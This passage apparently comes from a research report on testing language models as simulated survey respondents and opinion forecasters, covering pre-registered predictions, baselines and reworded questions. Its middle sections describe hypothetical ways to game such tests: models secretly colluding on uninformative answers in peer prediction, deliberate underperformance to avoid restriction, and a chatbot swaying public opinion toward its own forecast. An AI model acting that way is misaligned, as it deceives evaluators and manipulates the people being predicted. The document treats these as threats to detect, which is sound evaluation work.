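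Changing the prompt can also make a model's predictions about individuals more accurate while making its forecast for the group less accurate. Suppose five of ten people support a policy. With one prompt, the model predicts that five people support it, but only two of those five do. It is right about four of the ten people, and its group forecast of 50% support is correct. With another prompt, it predicts support from all five supporters and three opponents. It is right about seven people, but its group forecast is 80%.

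In a November 2026 study of vaccine attitudes, Huang and Lee varied the style of the prompt and where it mentioned the person's party. Agreement with individuals' answers rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, although only seven of the increases were clear after they corrected for the number of tests. The fit to the whole group usually improved as well, with 15 of the 17 clear changes being improvements. Both exceptions involved Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a question about confidence in the government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety. A more formal prompt brought its answers closer to individuals' answers but moved the overall distribution further from the real one.

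Even the gains for individuals were not all real improvements, because the average squared error went up in eight of the 23 cases. The agreement measure partly depends on how spread out the predictions are, so it can rise without the predictions getting closer to people's answers.

A simple statistical model, given the same six facts about each person as the language models, predicted people's answers better than they did in four of six comparisons under the original prompt, and about equally well in the other two. The statistical model had the advantage of learning from other respondents' answers.

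### Surface cues and empty agreement

In an ideological Turing test, a model could pass by using slogans, slang and a suitable level of anger. Researchers have seen something similar in the ordinary Turing test, where GPT-4.5 passed only when given instructions about personality and style, and judges relied heavily on how a witness wrote. This has not been shown for political views, because none of the experiments above used a model as the imitator. A researcher could check for it by removing slogans from genuine statements and adding them to imitations. If the judges' verdicts depend on the slogans, a pass is weak evidence that the imitator understands the view.

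Peer prediction has no human judge to fool, but the models could collude. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, a model earns more when its answer helps a separate model, the expert, to predict another model's answer. Suppose the expert starts at 50% on a yes-or-no question, and that two honest models agree 80% of the time. On average, each earns

0.8 × log(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.5) = 0.19

Now suppose that two other models secretly answer "yes" whenever the question has an even number of words, so they always agree. Once the expert has learned to expect them to agree, each earns log(1/0.5), or 0.69, for answers that contain no information about the subject. If the expert discovers the rule, it can predict both answers and the reward drops to zero. Always answering "yes" earns nothing for the same reason. Mixing in questions with known answers would quickly expose the word-counting rule.

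Collusion of this kind is hypothetical here, but uninformative agreement has been observed. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, when the best model missed a poll result by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. Models with similar training can make the same mistakes without coordinating.

### Underperforming on purpose

A model might benefit from forecasting badly if a high score led developers to restrict it, for instance out of concern that predicting people well could help it manipulate them. This too is only a possibility for disagreement prediction, and none of the studies above tested for it.

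A crude attempt to hide the ability to predict disagreement would be easy to detect. Random guessing should pick the majority side of a yes-or-no question about half the time, so a model that is wrong 90% of the time must be good at telling which side that is. But a model that always answers close to 50/50 is hard to distinguish from one that lacks the ability.

Training can also lower a score unintentionally. Ku and colleagues suspect that safety training made their models hedge about Taiwan's independence, a very sensitive subject. When they removed that training, the effects on accuracy differed greatly across model families. This makes a low score weaker evidence of ignorance.

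### Changing the people being predicted

A forecast can become more accurate by influencing the result. Suppose half of a population supports a policy, a well-publicised forecast puts support at 60%, and the publicity moves opinion a fifth of the way towards the forecast. A poll then finds 52% support, so the forecast is off by 8 points instead of 10. A chatbot that many people consult about the policy could have a larger effect by arguing for one side. None of the forecasting studies above measured this effect, so it remains a hypothetical way to pass the test.

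Some survey responses may also come from AI. Pew Research Center notes that some bad actors use it to fake responses at scale. If real people divide evenly between yes and no, and a tenth of the responses come from a model that always answers yes, the poll will show 55% yes. A similar model could then improve its score on the test by predicting that people answer as it does.

### Registering predictions before the data exist

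The surest way to prevent a model from recalling a result is to record its forecast before anyone has the result. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) did this with an annual survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. The researchers created a simulated version of each of the 1,271 participants in the 2025 survey, using that person's profile and answers to 258 questions. GPT-4.1 then answered 22 questions that were new to the 2026 survey. The researchers registered the predictions and their planned analysis on 8 July 2026, before the survey began, and later compared the predictions with the answers of 1,161 residents.

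They tested whether the model put the questions in the right order, for example from the lowest average answer to the highest. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. To see how well any forecaster could do, they also split the real respondents into random halves and compared the two orders:

| Questions ranked by | Model and respondents | Two halves of the respondents |
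|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Gap between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model predicted fairly well which questions would separate city from county residents. It failed to do the same for conservatives and liberals, but those groups differed so little on local matters such as shops, windows and travel that ranking the questions by the size of the gap gave quite different orders in the two halves of the sample.

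A model can produce a good ranking and still predict poorly how people divide. The simulated answers differed detectably from the real distribution on 20 of the 22 questions. The model predicted that 85% of residents would say they walk a few times a week, but 16% said so. It also overestimated how much residents knew, predicting that 4% would know nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, when the real figure was 56%.

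Registration rules out recall of the 2026 results and prevents researchers from tuning the prompt to them. Bafna and colleagues chose their prompt using earlier waves and then froze it. The model could still have recalled older results, because the survey had asked ten of the 22 questions in 2024. But the correlation for average answers rose to 0.80 without those ten, so it probably did not come from memory of the 2024 wave.

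The study also offers some weak evidence against deliberate underperformance. If GPT-4.1 had been underperforming on purpose, training it on real respondents' answers should have improved its predictions a lot. Two versions trained that way ranked the average answers no better than the original, although they ranked the spread of answers somewhat better.

Registering a forecast cannot prevent it from influencing respondents, and publishing it early would make that more likely. Researchers can keep the forecast sealed until the interviews are over.

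Verasight froze its synthetic forecasts for 14 Senate races five weeks before the 2026 vote. The forecasts were right in 9 of the races, and polling averages from the same day were right in 10.

### Writing new questions and using unpublished groups

Researchers can test a model without waiting for a scheduled survey by writing new questions and asking people to answer them. Nine of the Baltimore questions were entirely new, including one about fear of deportation and one about how wide people open their windows. New wording prevents a model from looking up the exact question, but the model can still copy the answers to the most similar old question or apply a stereotype.

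The researcher also has to be careful about what else is in the prompt. Surveys often ask a series of closely related questions, such as whether people like each of several politicians. In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, showing the strongest models the real result for one question in such a series made their forecasts for another worth more than five times as many respondents.

A cheaper alternative is to keep the old question and calculate the answers for a group whose results nobody has published. Doudkin did this for three groups, each defined by four demographic characteristics. Repeating the national result missed the real answers by an average of 7 points, and neither simulated respondents nor a direct estimate did better. On national results, asking directly for percentages had beaten simulated panels in all nine comparisons. A model that does well on a published national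 table may therefore predict the groups behind it poorly, although three groups are too few to establish this.

### Baselines that use only the shortcut

A researcher can measure how much of a score a shortcut can explain by building a forecaster that uses only that shortcut. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* includes several. One that gave every answer an equal share was worth 4 respondents, and one that used another population's real answer to the same question was worth 10. The five open models were worth only 6 to 8, so they did worse than the forecaster that borrowed another population's answer.

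Ku and colleagues used baselines for predicting individuals:

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always choose the most common answer | 46.6% |
| Statistical model, demographics only | 47.0% |
| Best language model | 52.1% |
| Statistical model, demographics and 28 earlier answers | 58.3% |

Predicting from demographics, which here included the person's party, worked barely better than always guessing the most common answer, so the language model's advantage must have come mainly from people's earlier answers. The last method did better than the language model, but it had learned from about 960 other respondents, while the language model had seen only the overall results.

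For predictions about groups, the baseline should be the national result, with and without a fixed gap between the parties. In one test on polls from after Claude Fable 5.2's training, the national result predicted a group's answers about as well as surveying 15 of its members. The model's own forecast was equivalent to surveying 27 members, and its forecast with the national result in the prompt was equivalent to surveying 163. Its forecasts evidently reflected some of the ways groups differ from the average, which Doudkin's models did not show. However, some of the groups were defined by party, ideology or past vote, and a fixed partisan gap would predict much of how those groups differ. Adding that gap to the baseline would show how much of the improvement a stereotype could explain.

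A "same as me" baseline predicts that the target will give the model's own answers, which shows how much the model gains from resembling its target. None of these baselines detects recall, because a model that remembers the detailed tables will beat them all.

### Several measures and reworded questions

Using several measures makes it harder to game the test by tuning a model to one of them. A researcher could report the error for the whole group, the error for individuals, the predicted gaps between groups and the number of answers that no simulated person gave. Researchers should also break averages down by question, because the worst tenth of questions accounted for half of the squared error for the best model on the older surveys. But a model that has memorised the results will do well on every measure.

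Rewording the questions is a better guard against memorisation. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on a standard knowledge exam, and most became less accurate when the researchers paraphrased the questions or referred to their content indirectly. In law and ethics, accuracy was on average 20 percentage points lower on the indirect versions than on the originals. Indirect questions may also be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole drop.

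Opinion surveys allow a more precise version of the test, because changing how a question is asked can shift the answers by a known amount. Support for the death penalty was lower in Pew's telephone surveys than in its online ones. A forecaster that remembers one figure will give it for both methods, while one that understands why people might answer an interviewer differently should predict a gap. Since Pew has published this result, a forecaster could have memorized the gap too, so a stronger test would reword a question in a new way and ask each version of a random half of the respondents.

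The test should also include wording changes that don't affect people's answers. Models can be too sensitive to wording. For example, GPT-3's forecast about keeping businesses open reversed when "I think" was replaced with "I believe that". A model that predicts a shift after every change will catch all the real shifts, so the researcher also has to count false alarms. Even then, a model could predict the shifts correctly from similar wording experiments in its training data, without understanding why people respond as they do.
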